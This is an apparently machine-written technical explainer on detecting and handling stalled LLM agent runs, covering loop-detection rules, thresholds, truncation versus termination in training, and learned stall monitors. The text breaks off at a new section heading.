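# Detecting stalled trajectories in LLM agents and handling them in training and evaluation

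## What a stalled trajectory is and how a run can end

A large language model (LLM) agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and ordinary software carries them out and returns the results. The model reads each result and chooses its next action. The full record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's outputs, its actions and the environment's replies, is called a trajectory, or run. Many runs end when the agent submits its work. Others are stalled trajectories, in which the agent keeps searching, editing and retrying without getting any closer to finishing, until it has used up its steps, tokens, time or money. The agent's operator pays for the wasted steps and might have been able to rescue the run. People who evaluate or train the agent have to decide how to count the run, and they usually count it as a plain failure,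 which discards a good deal of information.

### The agent loop

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of infinite loops in agent software, describes the usual cycle, in which the agent reasons, calls a tool, observes the result and updates its state until it completes the task or reaches an execution limit. This limit is called the budget, and it caps the steps, tokens, time or money that one run can use. The harness is the software around the model that executes the actions, returns the results and enforces the budget.

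Suppose an agent has to fix a function that misreads dates. The agent searches for the function's name, and the harness runs the search and returns three file names. The agent opens one, writes a script that reproduces the bug, changes four lines and runs the tests. One test still fails, so the agent reads the error message, makes another edit and runs the tests again. They all pass, and the agent issues a submit command. With this command, called the submission, the agent declares that it has finished and hands over the result for grading.

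Real runs often take dozens of steps. The software company nilenso analysed 2,920 runs by four 2025 models on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which the agent must write a patch that makes failing tests pass. According to nilenso's *Reference Tables*, the median run took 29 steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 78 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 spent 57% of its steps reading and searching and 15% editing source code, so long stretches without code changes are normal.

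Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can set a run's budget in clock time, messages, model calls, tokens or cost. Its documentation page *Setting Limits* recommends some combination of these because a model may get "stuck" on a task that it has no realistic prospect of completing. Inspect can also limit working time, which excludes time spent waiting for a busy model provider or a person's approval. A limit only helps if it covers the whole cycle, which is the main point of *When Agents Do Not Stop*. For example, a three-minute timeout on each command does not stop an agent from issuing the same two-minute command two hundred times.

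### Stalls and their look-alikes

A run has stalled when it continues without submitting a result or making progress towards one. Progress includes gaining information, such as ruling out a suspected cause of the bug, even if the program is as broken as before. In the date example, a stalled agent might change a line, run the test, get an error, change the line back, get the earlier error, and repeat the two edits for the rest of its budget.

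*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Its "progress stalls" are stretches in which the agent loops, repeats equivalent actions or otherwise makes no meaningful change. In its data, failed runs took on average 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones for the small model EvoCUA-8B, and 2.5 times as many for Qwen3-VL-8B. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) also reports that failed coding runs were consistently longer than successful ones and varied more in length.

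Some long runs are slow rather than stalled. If the date test fails five times with five different errors, each further down the file, the agent is making progress. In nilenso's tables, the model with the longest median run, Sonnet 4.5, solved the most tasks (43.7%), and the one with the shortest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the fewest (19.5%). Repeated checks don't prove that a run has stalled either. Sonnet 4.5 ran a check with no edit since the previous check about 13 times per run, compared with roughly once for GPT-5, which solved 36.3%. Presumably many of those checks covered different tests. A detector that treated them as a loop would have interrupted some of the most successful runs in the set. Interrupting a run that would have succeeded is called a false stop.

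A run can also go wrong without stalling. Wei and colleagues use the term "silent semantic drift" for runs in which each action looks plausible but the agent is no longer working toward the user's goal. For example, the agent might fix a date function in the wrong module, see that module's tests pass and submit. A sizable fraction of the failed runs in their study ended with the model declaring the task done. Looking for repetition will not catch silent drift, because the agent may not repeat itself, so a person or an automated check has to compare the work with the goal.

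The agent cannot complete some tasks from inside its environment, and experimenters sometimes create such tasks on purpose. For example, the date test might need a database whose password the agent doesn't have. The agent's attempts may be varied and sensible, but none can succeed. From the outside this can look exactly like a stall, and it usually becomes one eventually, but the remedy is different because a hint or a stronger model will not supply the password. Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, has a separate state for this. Roitman (2026) explains in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that a task becomes "input-required" when it lacks a credential or the answer to a question, whereas "failed" means that an unrecoverable error has occurred.

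Finally, the infrastructure may have failed. If the container that holds the code dies, every command will time out, and the log will show the agent trying one thing after another to no effect. nilenso counted between 770 and 964 blank actions for each model and attributed them to rate limits and full context windows. A rule that checks only actions would treat these as an agent repeatedly doing nothing.

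A broken harness is sometimes hard to distinguish from a weak agent. In nilenso's *Trajectory shapes* (2026), GPT-5's tool calls fail in about 20% of steps, and the accompanying tables show that most of its failures come from a single cluster of malformed shell and patch commands. These failures could be blamed on the model or on a harness that did not suit the way the model writes commands, and the choice matters a lot when comparing models.

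### The endings a harness should log

Six endings deserve separate entries in the log. The last column gives the details that are hard to recover afterwards.

| Ending | What happens | What to keep with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submission | The agent submits and the grader accepts the result | Steps and cost, and any help the agent received |
| Wrong submission | The agent submits and the grader rejects the result | The grader's output |
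| Handoff | The agent ends its own attempt and reports what outside help it needs | The request, and later whether it was justified |
| Stop by a detector | A rule or model judges from the trajectory so far that the run has stalled, and ends it | The step and the evidence that triggered the stop |
| Truncation | The harness ends the run at a limit before the agent has submitted or stopped | Which limit: steps, tokens or time |
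| Infrastructure error | A container, a model provider or the grader itself breaks | The component, and whether a retry worked |

Existing tools can already record many of the ways a run ends. UK AISI's *inspect ai.event*, a reference page for Inspect's logs, defines an event that records which type of limit halted a run: message, time, working time, token, operator or custom. The custom type suits a stall detector, which can raise it in its own code and attach a message. Research on diagnosis draws finer distinctions. For instance, *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between repeating steps, continuing after the task is complete, and stopping too early.

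In practice, these endings overlap. In nilenso's data, 185 of GPT-5's 730 runs contain both a submission and an error condition, such as a timeout or a full context window. Inspect also scores whatever output exists when a run reaches a limit, although UK AISI warns that the result will nearly always be "incorrect". Recording both what stopped each run and whether it left a result to grade is therefore safer than giving each run a single label.

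Suppose the harness kept only the first row of the table and recorded every other outcome as "failed". GPT-5 would then have failed 465 of its 730 tasks. In 358 of these it submitted a patch that did not fix the problem, and in the other 107 it never submitted anything. The harness's exit codes show that 53 of those 107 runs ended in general errors, 24 in command timeouts, 13 by exceeding the total time limit, 9 with a full context window and 7 in formatting errors, while one run had no exit code. A wrong patch may call for a better model and a command that hangs calls for a shorter timeout, but a developer who sees only "failed" can't tell which problem occurred.

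It also makes the models harder to compare. GPT-5 failed to submit in 107 runs, and Sonnet 4.5 in only 12. If GPT-5's missing submissions had been right as often as the ones it made, its score would have risen from 36.3% to about 42.5%, close to Sonnet's 43.7%. That estimate is surely too high, because the runs that broke off were probably on harder tasks. But a reader who has only the two percentages cannot tell that missing submissions might explain part of the gap. None of these exit codes means "stalled", so a stalled run could be counted under the time limit or the full context window, or among the wrong patches if the agent eventually gave up and submitted what it had.

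*Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) provides a more direct measurement. The researchers tested an agent on 217 questions about long videos, chosen because it was prone to loop on them. It returned no answer in 32 runs, of which 29 had exhausted the budget and 3 had hit tool errors. When the researchers had the harness issue warnings once a run had used 65% of its budget, every run returned an answer and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.8%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 2.3 to 15.2 points. The original 35.0% therefore partly reflected the agent's failure to stop and answer, as well as its understanding of video. The size of the gain is specific to this set of loop-prone questions. The researchers saw no endless runs on any of their five benchmarks when Claude Opus 4.6 directed the agent instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

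Software can lose the distinction between a wrong answer and no answer even after it has been recorded. Inspect labels the two differently, but as UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains, both count as zero by default, and the default averaging over repeated attempts turns the no-answer label into a number before any metric is computed.

### Termination and truncation

A version of this problem arose in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, before LLM agents were common. Training software usually resets the environment after a fixed number of steps so that the agent experiences a variety of situations. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), which describes a standard library of training environments, defines two ways a run, or episode, can end. Termination happens when the agent reaches a state that ends the task, whether through success, failure or something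 else in the task itself. In truncation, an outside limit, such as a cap on steps, stops an episode that could have continued.

The difference matters because many learning methods estimate the value of a state, meaning the rewards that the agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards discounted. After a termination there are no further rewards, so the value is zero. After a truncation the value is whatever the agent would have gone on to earn, and nobody observed that. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out how to handle the two cases. For a simple method that updates its estimate after each step, the target *y* is

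$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment itself ended the episode} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *γ* is the discount factor (a little below 1), and *v̂*(*s′*) is the estimated value of the state just reached. Using this estimate in place of unobserved future rewards is called bootstrapping. Suppose the harness cuts off a coding run at step 60, with no reward so far, in a state with an estimated value of 0.6. With *γ* = 0.99, the target is 0.594. If the code treats the cutoff as a termination, it sets the target to 0, and the agent learns to value a half-repaired program no more than a ruined one.

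This remedy is right only if the limit is not part of the task. If it is, Pardo and colleagues argue that reaching the limit is a genuine termination and that the agent's input must include the time remaining. Otherwise, a situation with fifty steps left can look identical to one with two steps left, even though their values differ, and the agent learns an average that is wrong for both.

They illustrate this with a small grid that has rewards of 50 and 20 in opposite corners, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps. An agent that treated timeouts as ordinary terminations and had no clock always set off for the nearer goal, even when it could not arrive in time. An agent with a clock stayed put when it was too late to reach a goal. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit and had no clock headed for the most rewarding goal, which is the best policy if the limit exists only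 for training. The contrast was greater in a simulated hopping robot. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, an agent that bootstrapped could hop for at least a million steps, which is the right behaviour for a task with no time limit. An agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This would have ended in a fall, but it gained some distance, so it is correct when the time limit is part of the task.

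Someone training an LLM agent has to decide whether the step limit is part of the task. If a benchmark fixes a budget of 100 steps and everyone reports results under it, the limit is arguably part of the task, and the agent should be able to see how many steps remain. If the limit exists only because hardware is expensive, and a user would have paid for another 50 steps, it is just part of the training setup. Many real budgets are a mix of the two.

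Pardo and colleagues extend the bootstrapping rule to any early ending that does not come from the environment. On that reading, a detector's stop and a crashed container are truncations, while a submission is a termination. A handoff is probably also a termination, since the agent chose to end the attempt. Bootstrapping after a detector's stop need not inflate the return of a stalled run, because the estimated value of a state in which the agent is repeating itself without progress should be low. This does depend on the estimate being good. Current training code still makes the distinction. For example, *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast reinforcement learning routines, uses a value of zero after a termination and requires a separate continuation value after a truncation.

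### Detect, respond, score, train

A procedure for handling stalled runs involves four decisions, each of which depends on the one before. The first is detection, which means deciding whether the trajectory so far shows a stall or only something that resembles one.

Deciding how to respond to a stall is separate from detecting it. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) describes a system that passes control from a fast policy to an LLM when the run starts to repeat itself. The paper makes clear that repetition is a sign of a stall but cannot identify a more productive action. Possible responses include redirecting the agent, restarting it, passing the run to a stronger model or a person, and letting it stop. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that manage computer networks, adds rolling back changes, which matters when an unfinished run has altered a live system.

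Scoring has to come after the response to a stall, because solving a task with help is a different result from solving it alone. Training comes last, when the designer must choose what reward to give a stopped or truncated run, or whether to leave it out of the update. The designer can only choose sensibly if the log still shows how the run ended and who intervened.

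## Detecting stalls with fixed rules

Fixed rules compare an agent's latest steps with earlier ones and flag a stall after a set number of repeats. They use almost no compute, less than any other kind of stall detector, because no model has to read the trajectory, and they always give the same result for the same log. They are good at catching an agent that repeats exactly the same steps. They often miss an agent that fails slightly differently each time, and they sometimes interrupt one that has a good reason to repeat itself.

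### Comparing and counting steps

Suppose an agent runs the same failing test twice, and the harness returns "1 failed in 0.42s" and then "1 failed in 0.47s". A detector that compares the raw text will treat these as different replies, so it first has to normalise them by removing irrelevant details such as durations, timestamps and process numbers. Actions need normalising too. The detector in OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, a guide for developers building agents with the company's software, ignores the order of the fields in a tool call and lets the developer choose which fields to compare for each tool.

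The detector then gives each normalised step a signature. This is often a hash, a short code that comes out the same whenever the input is the same. DeepEval's *Agent Loop Detection*, which documents a metric in an evaluation library, hashes only the tool's name and arguments. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, include the reply as well:

$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t),\, o_t)$$

Here *x* is the signature of step *t*, *a* is the tool call, *κ* normalises the call, and *o* is the reply. A step is a repeat if its signature matches an earlier one. Including the reply matters a lot for coding agents. An agent that edits a file and reruns a test makes the same call as before, but if the error has changed, the agent has learned something and the step is not a repeat.

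The designer also has to decide how far back to look. Chen and colleagues compare each step with the whole run so far. Roitman's sliding-window formula defines a loop as two actions with the same hash at most *W* steps apart. A short window misses slow cycles, but a long one flags the agent even when it had good reason to reopen a file.

Finally, the detector counts repeats and fires at a threshold. Published rules differ in what resets the count:

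- *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a streak of five consecutive calls with byte-identical arguments. Any different call ends the streak, including a request for the next page of the same file.
- OpenRouter keeps a separate streak for each tool. Calls to other tools don't reset it, but a change in the tool's own inputs does.
- DeepEval counts identical calls anywhere in the run and flags three of them as a mild problem and six as a severe one.

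Some detectors run before the agent acts. *CANDID* (2026) describes one for an agent that operates a computer's graphical interface. The detector compares each proposed action with recent ones and counts the proposal as the last repeat, so a threshold of *r* needs only *r* − 1 matching actions in the log. It compares actions by a deliberately coarse signature, which consists of the action type, any target coordinates, and a simplified version of the command. Because coarse signatures produce more false matches, the system then asks the agent's own model to confirm the loop from a screenshot and the recent steps.

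Even a very simple rule for detecting repetition finds real cases. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defined repetitive action as three or more consecutive turns using the same tool with exactly the same arguments, and found it in 12.4% of one model's samples. In one sample, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal three times.

### The OpenHands detector

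OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has one of the better-documented stall detectors. The detector is on by default and can halt the run when it detects a stall. The documentation lists five stall patterns, and the source code from 2025 gives the exact conditions. That code comes from an older part of the project, so current versions may differ in detail.

| Pattern | Documented threshold | Condition in the 2025 code |
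|---|---|---|
| Same action, same reply | 4 or more times | The last four actions match each other, and so do the last four replies |
| Same action, errors | 3 or more times | The last three actions match, and all three replies are errors |
| Messages without action | 3 or more messages | The agent's last three messages are identical, with no tool reply between them |
| Alternation between two action–reply pairs | 6 or more cycles | The two pairs take turns over the last six steps |
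| Repeated context-window errors | No number | Ten attempts to shorten the history, with nothing else between them |

The code differs slightly from the documentation. The documentation gives six cycles as the threshold for alternation, which would take twelve steps, but the code fires after six steps, or three cycles. The documentation also describes the message pattern as consecutive messages without meaningful progress, but the code requires three identical messages. An agent that writes "Let me think", "Actually, let me reconsider" and "I need another approach" would not trigger the rule.

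The definition of a match is at least as important as the thresholds. According to the documentation, the detector compares actions by tool, content and thought (the text the model writes alongside its command), so it misses an agent that runs the same command four times with four differently worded thoughts. The code is more lenient with shell output. It treats two replies as equal if the command and exit code match, even if the printed text differs. The exit code shows whether a command succeeded, so every successful run of the same command counts as the same reply.

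The detector in the current version checks only events after the latest user message. Agent Camp's *OpenHands 源码剖析*, a Chinese-language walk-through of the code, explains that a new instruction from the user may change the task, so earlier repetition may no longer be a sign of a stall. This rule is sensible in a conversation but risky in an unattended evaluation. If the evaluation software answers every idle turn with an automatic user message such as "please continue", the count of repetitions restarts each time. The 2025 code avoided this with a separate mode for unattended runs, which removed user messages and checked the rest of the history. The simplified code that Agent Camp quotes also reports a malformed tool call to the model as a user message. If the full program does the same, an agent that keeps producing malformed calls will keep restarting the count.

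### Rules for missing progress

Another approach is to ignore the actions and check whether anything has changed. For an agent that works on a screen, the detector can hash the screen's contents. This catches an agent that clicks on five different buttons that do nothing, which a rule that compares actions would miss. zeptoclaw, an open-source agent program, raises an alert at the third unchanged screen in a row. AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)* has a similar rule, and its example code warns at 8 and aborts the run at 15.

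For coding agents, the obvious things to track are files and tests. The harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) checks its execution record for repeats of a failing command, several occurrences of the same error, and rereading of the same material without an edit. A detector could also store the set of failing tests after each test run and fire if that set stays the same through, say, five different edits. But a rule that fires after ten steps without a changed file will interrupt a lot of normal work, since GPT-5 spent more than half of its steps reading and searching in the nilenso figures.

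Tests and file hashes don't exist for every task. *Magentic-One* (2024), a Microsoft system in which one agent directs several others, instead uses a stall counter that depends on a model's judgement. Before each action, the directing agent, called the Orchestrator, assesses whether the request is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, and whether it is making progress. It also chooses which agent acts next and what to tell it. If the Orchestrator detects a loop or a lack of progress, it adds one to the counter. In Microsoft's experiments, the Orchestrator had to stop and revise its plan once the counter exceeded 2.

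The counter lets the agents recover from a small error without triggering a new plan, and it works for tasks such as web research, where there is no test to run. But only the counting follows a fixed rule, and the Orchestrator still judges what counts as progress. If it wrongly labels a fifth similar search as progress, the counter does not increase.

### A twelve-step example

Here is an invented trace for the date bug from earlier. The agent writes no thoughts alongside its commands, and the detector removes test durations from replies before comparing them.

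| Step | Action | Reply | Rule that fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the date function | Three file names | |
| 2 | Open the date file | The file's contents | |
| 3 | Run the test | Fails: day and month swapped | |
| 4 | Change line 40 | Saved | |
| 5 | Run the test | Fails: wrong leap year | |
| 6 | Change line 40 back | Saved | |
| 7 | Run the test | Fails: day and month swapped | Three identical calls anywhere in the run |
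| 8 | Make the change from step 4 again | Saved | |
| 9 | Run the test | Fails: wrong leap year | Second return to an earlier state |
| 10 | Run the test | Fails: wrong leap year | |
| 11 | Run the test | Fails: wrong leap year | |
| 12 | Run the test | Fails: wrong leap year | OpenHands: same action, same reply |

Counting identical calls over the whole run catches the stall at step 7, but only by luck. The count includes every test run, so it would also have reached three if the agent had fixed a different bug before each test run.

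Checking for repeated states works better. If the state is the contents of the date file plus the test's error, then at step 7 the agent returns to its state from step 3, which could be a deliberate undo. At step 9 it returns to its state from step 5, so it is now repeating a cycle, and a rule that allows one return fires. A rule that checks only whether the file has changed recently would not fire, because the agent keeps changing it.

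The OpenHands rule for repeated actions and replies fires at step 12, after four identical test runs in a row. The error rule doesn't fire at step 11, the third identical run that fails, because the 2025 code reserves the error type for failures that the harness reports. A test command that runs and fails returns ordinary output with a non-zero exit code. The streak rule that needs five identical calls would have fired at step 13.

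OpenHands misses the loop in steps 4 to 9. The agent changes a line, tests, changes it back and tests again, so the cycle is four steps long, but the alternation rule only recognises cycles of two. Even if the agent had continued like this for the rest of its budget, none of the five patterns would have matched. This is a serious gap because undoing and redoing an edit is a natural way for a coding agent to stall. The longer window that *CANDID* uses for cyclic patterns covers at least eight actions, just enough to hold two rounds of this loop.

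### False stops and missed loops

Waiting is the most predictable cause of false stops. Suppose an agent starts a build and checks it with the same status command, which prints 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The 2025 OpenHands comparison treats the four replies as matching because all four commands succeed, so the detector halts the run just as the build finishes. Comparing the printed output would fix this case, but a build that prints "still running" four times would still trigger the rule. CleverThis's stall-checking code ignores sleep commands when it counts repeats and treats a turn that is waiting for a tool's result as activity. OpenRouter lets developers override the response for tools whose repeated calls are harmless.

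Repeated test runs can also look like a stall. Under OpenRouter's default counting, an agent that runs the same test command after each of four genuine edits builds up a streak, because edits made with another tool don't reset it. Adding the reply to the signature helps, but an agent may also have a good reason to rerun an unchanged test, such as to check whether it fails at random.

Exact matching also misses many loops. If an agent searches for "date parser bug", then "date parsing error", then "bug in date parser", each call has a different hash. DeepEval never counts refined search queries as repeats, which avoids flagging real research but also misses this loop. Its metric also compares the text of consecutive model outputs and flags them when their similarity reaches 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The joint evaluation that found the "HEAD NORTH" loop used a looser limit of 75% overlap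 and caught a model that kept announcing that it was giving up without ever doing so. But word overlap is a poor measure of meaning. DeepEval gives "Search for Paris weather" followed by "Look up the forecast in Paris" as an example of a miss. Catching such rephrasings usually takes a model that reads the run, such as a learned classifier.

When a model makes several tool calls in one turn, a detector that reads a flat list of actions can raise a false alarm or miss a stall. If the model sends five identical calls at once, the detector could fire after that single turn, before the model has seen any result. OpenRouter avoids this by counting the five as one. If the model sends the same three different calls every turn, the flat list contains a cycle of three, which neither the OpenHands repetition rule nor its alternation rule matches. Giving each turn one signature that covers all its calls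 and replies solves both problems.

### Choosing thresholds from successful runs

The thresholds in these tools range from 3 to 15. Agent Camp describes the OpenHands defaults as based on experience but gives no supporting data. Anyone with a few hundred logged runs can use them to choose a better threshold than the default.

Chen and colleagues found that, across six models from the Qwen3 and Gemini families, 59.5% of runs with at least one exact repeat failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. A repeat is therefore a warning sign, but about 40% of the runs that contained one still succeeded. The failure rate among runs with a repeat also varied a lot between models. It was 85% for Qwen3-8B and 48% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so stopping Gemini 3.1 Pro at its first repeat would have ended more runs that went on to succeed than runs that went on to fail.

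A better threshold comes from replaying the rule over runs that succeeded. For each successful run, record the highest value that the rule's counter reached, *M*. Among *n* successful runs, the false-stop rate at a threshold *k* is

$$F(k) = \frac{\text{number of successful runs with } M \ge k}{n}$$

The threshold is then the smallest *k* that keeps *F* below the acceptable rate. Suppose that in 400 successful runs, the longest streak of identical steps was at least 3 in 22 runs, at least 4 in 6 runs, and 5 in one run. A threshold of 3 would have interrupted 5.5% of the successful runs, a threshold of 4 would have interrupted 1.5%, and a threshold of 5 would have interrupted 0.25%, so 5 is the right choice if the acceptable rate is 1%.

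This estimate is unreliable when there are few runs. If a rule never fires in 100 successful runs, the true rate at which it fires on successful runs could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Choosing the threshold on one set of runs and checking it on another also helps.

If a detector was already halting runs at four repeats, the logs contain no run that repeated itself four times and then recovered, so a threshold of four will appear to cause no false alarms. To find the real false alarm rate, the detector has to run for a while in a mode that records alarms without acting on them.

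The next step is to replay the same threshold over the failed runs to count how many it catches and how many steps were left when it fired. Suppose the rule fires in 100 runs, five of which would have succeeded, and stopping each run saves 40 steps. The 4,000 saved steps are enough for 80 new attempts of 50 steps each. The rule is worth having if more than five of those attempts would succeed.

These numbers apply only to the model, tools and harness that produced the logs. Sonnet 4.5 typically makes a dozen or so checks per run without an edit, so it would need a higher limit on test commands than GPT-5. When Chen and colleagues' harness began to summarise older history to save space, the share of Qwen3-8B runs with a repeat rose from 29.0% to 57.3%. The detector should therefore read the full log rather than the summary that the model receives.

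The acceptable rate also depends on what happens after the rule fires. A reminder adds only one message, so it can come early, while ending the run requires stronger evidence. This is presumably why AutoControl has separate thresholds for warnings and aborts.

### Hard caps and checks before the run

No set of patterns covers every loop, so a harness also needs limits that apply whatever the agent does. CleverThis sets its thresholds conservatively because a limit on clock time will eventually end the run. *Magentic-One* also allows a maximum number of attempts or a time limit. A small harness may have only limits of this kind. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines and relies on cost and step limits. Its self-reported results on a standard coding benchmark are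 in the same range as those of far larger systems, so a good score does not require elaborate stall detection.

A cap can't distinguish a slow run from a stalled one. Roitman gives 50 steps as an example of a limit, which would have cut off more than half of Sonnet 4.5's SWE-Bench Pro runs, since their median length was 78 steps. The lengths of successful runs are again the best guide, and a cap somewhat above the longest of them will rarely cause a false stop. But it will also let a stalled run waste a lot of steps, so caps work best as a backup to more specific rules.

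A cap also has to cover the whole loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-Scan, which checks this in an agent's source code without running it. IAL-Scan first extracts the loops, model calls, tool calls and limits from the code, including loops that a framework creates implicitly, for example when a developer connects two workflow stages so that each leads to the other. It then builds a graph from this information and searches for cycles that can repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to the agent's history. For each cycle, it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A condition such as "continue until the model stops requesting tools" doesn't count as a limit, because the model might never stop. Finally, an LLM reviews the cycles without such a limit and discards those that look harmless.

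The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 repositories and got 74 reports. Two researchers reviewed each report by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. In one confirmed case, the program asked a model for a plan, discarded any error in reading the answer, and asked again, with no limit on attempts. Most of the six false alarms had a valid limit in an unexpected place, such as a framework's default setting. A confirmed report means that the code has no effective limit, not that anyone saw the agent run forever.

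IAL-Scan's precision depends heavily on its final LLM step. Without it, IAL-Scan reports 340 candidates, of which only 68 (20%) are real. The LLM is also inconsistent. Three runs with the same model yielded 68, 64 and 60 confirmed faults. The reports of two other LLM-based methods included seven real faults that IAL-Scan had missed. It therefore finds at most about 91% of the faults, and probably fewer, since all three methods may have missed some.

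IAL-Scan excludes stalls that leave no trace in the source code, so a clean result does not show that the agent will make progress. For example, a program with a working limit of 100 steps passes the check even if its agent spends 90 of them rewording the same search.

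## Detecting stalls with learned monitors and the agent's own reports

To write a fixed rule, someone has to know in advance what a stall looks like. A learned monitor learns the pattern from past runs, so it can catch an agent that words the same futile step differently each time. But it needs labelled data, and its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule. Asking the agent whether it is making progress would need no training, but current agents answer unreliably.

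### Training a stall classifier

The Stuck Monitor of Wei and colleagues is a good example because it has few parts. At each step it receives the agent's reasoning and action for that step and for up to five steps before it. It gets no screenshots and no description of the task. The researchers built it as follows:

1. They collected 300 runs by an agent that operates graphical interfaces.
2. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.2, read each run and list the steps at which the agent was stuck. The prompt's criteria include error loops and several steps without meaningful progress.
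3. They repeated this five times. A step counted as stuck if at least three passes listed it and as not stuck if none did. They threw out steps that only one or two passes listed.
4. They trained ModernBERT, a text classifier with 149 million parameters, on 80% of the data to output the probability that a step is stuck.
5. They set a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm when the probability reaches it.

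In one of their runs, the agent was shopping on the games site Steam when a dropdown menu opened by accident. To close it, the agent pressed Escape and then clicked elsewhere on the page. A rule that compares actions would find no repeat, but the agent wrote the same aim in its reasoning at each step, which a text classifier can detect.

A second classifier, the Milestone Monitor, is meant to catch silent drift. It also reads the task description, and it predicts whether the current step completes a meaningful part of the task. When it fires, a stronger model compares the current screen with the one saved at the last milestone and checks whether the work still serves the user's goal.

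### What the test scores measure

Wei and colleagues tested both monitors on the remaining 20% of the data. They also had GPT-5.2 label the same steps again to check how consistent its labels were. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of real cases that the monitor detects, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
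| Stuck Monitor | 93.9% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.2, labelling stuck steps again | 96.5% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| Milestone Monitor | 94.1% | 59.4% | 64.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.2, labelling milestones again | 94.3% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.1% |

The two monitors have nearly the same accuracy, but the Milestone Monitor is much weaker. The precision and recall imply that about 36% of the test steps were stuck and only about 7% were milestones, so a program that never reported a milestone would have scored almost 93% accuracy.

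By the same arithmetic, the Stuck Monitor fires on about 5% of the steps that are not stuck. That lowers precision only a little when a third of all steps are stuck. If only 5% of steps were stuck, as might happen with a stronger agent, precision would fall from 91% to about 49%. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found the same weakness in monitors that read an agent's internal states. They recommend using such monitors to rank runs for review, not to replace the review.

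The test was also easier than real use. It left out the ambiguous steps, which a live monitor has to score, and the researchers chose the best version of each classifier by its F1 on the test data. A replication should also keep each run entirely in either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring windows share most of their text.

The more basic limitation is that the labels come from GPT-5.2 and may be wrong. An F1 of 91.5% means that the classifier closely matches those labels. If GPT-5.2 regularly labels an agent as stalled when it is only waiting, the classifier will learn the same error, and its F1 won't drop as a result. The labelling prompt could also introduce errors. It includes the whole run, so GPT-5.2 can use later steps that the classifier won't see. Its sample answer for a run that isn't stuck reads "Agent completed task successfully", which might lead GPT-5.2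 to confuse failing with being stuck. Having people label a few hundred steps would be a cheap way to check for these errors.

### Graded scores from a model judge

A yes-or-no label hides how badly an agent is stuck. Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, instead give each turn a stagnation score from 0 to 1, which they use to train small models to stagnate less. Two of their three versions compare the turn with every earlier turn and keep the closest match:

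$$S_i = \max_{j<i}\ \mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *x* is the agent's reasoning and action at a turn. The lexical version measures similarity by the longest sequence of words that the two turns share in the same order. The semantic version converts each turn into a vector that represents its meaning and measures the angle between the vectors.

For the third version, a GPT-5.4 model reads the run and scores every turn after the first. Its prompt defines stagnation as repeating strategies that have already failed, without meaningful progress, and describes the scale:

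| Score | Meaning in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | An entirely different strategy, query or line of reasoning |
| 0.2 | A clearly different approach that builds on earlier results |
| 0.4 | Minor overlap, with meaningful new elements |
| 0.6 | A similar strategy with only superficial variation |
| 0.8 | Nearly the same action or reasoning as before |
| 1.0 | A verbatim copy of an action that failed |

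For three small Qwen3 models working on maths problems and web questions, the correlations between the versions ranged from 0.93 to 0.98. So the lexical score, which takes almost no compute, may be enough for a small model that is badly stuck. The result is weaker evidence about capable agents, whose stalls are subtler, and it doesn't provide a threshold for detecting stalls. Cao and colleagues mostly compare a small model's score with that of the larger model it learned from, because some tasks involve a lot of harmless overlap, such as rerunning the tests after every edit.

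The judge can allow for such overlap because it also reads the environment's replies. But the prompt cuts each reply to 600 characters, and the relevant line in a long test log may come after that. The prompt also contains the whole finished run. A developer who wants live scores has to send only the steps so far, and should measure accuracy the same way, because a judge that sees turn 30 when scoring turn 10 has information it wouldn't have during a live run.

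*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) argues against any use of live model judges, because an agent already behaves differently from run to run and a judge that also varies adds to the instability, even with a detailed rubric. The paper's system instead runs deterministic checks on a structured record of the run. The figures from Wei and colleagues partly support the objection. GPT-5.2 matched its own milestone labels with an F1 of only 77.1%, although it was far more consistent about stalls, at 92.7%. A trained classifier always gives the same text the same score, but its training labels still contain any inconsistency from the judge that produced them.

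### Predicting failure from final outcomes

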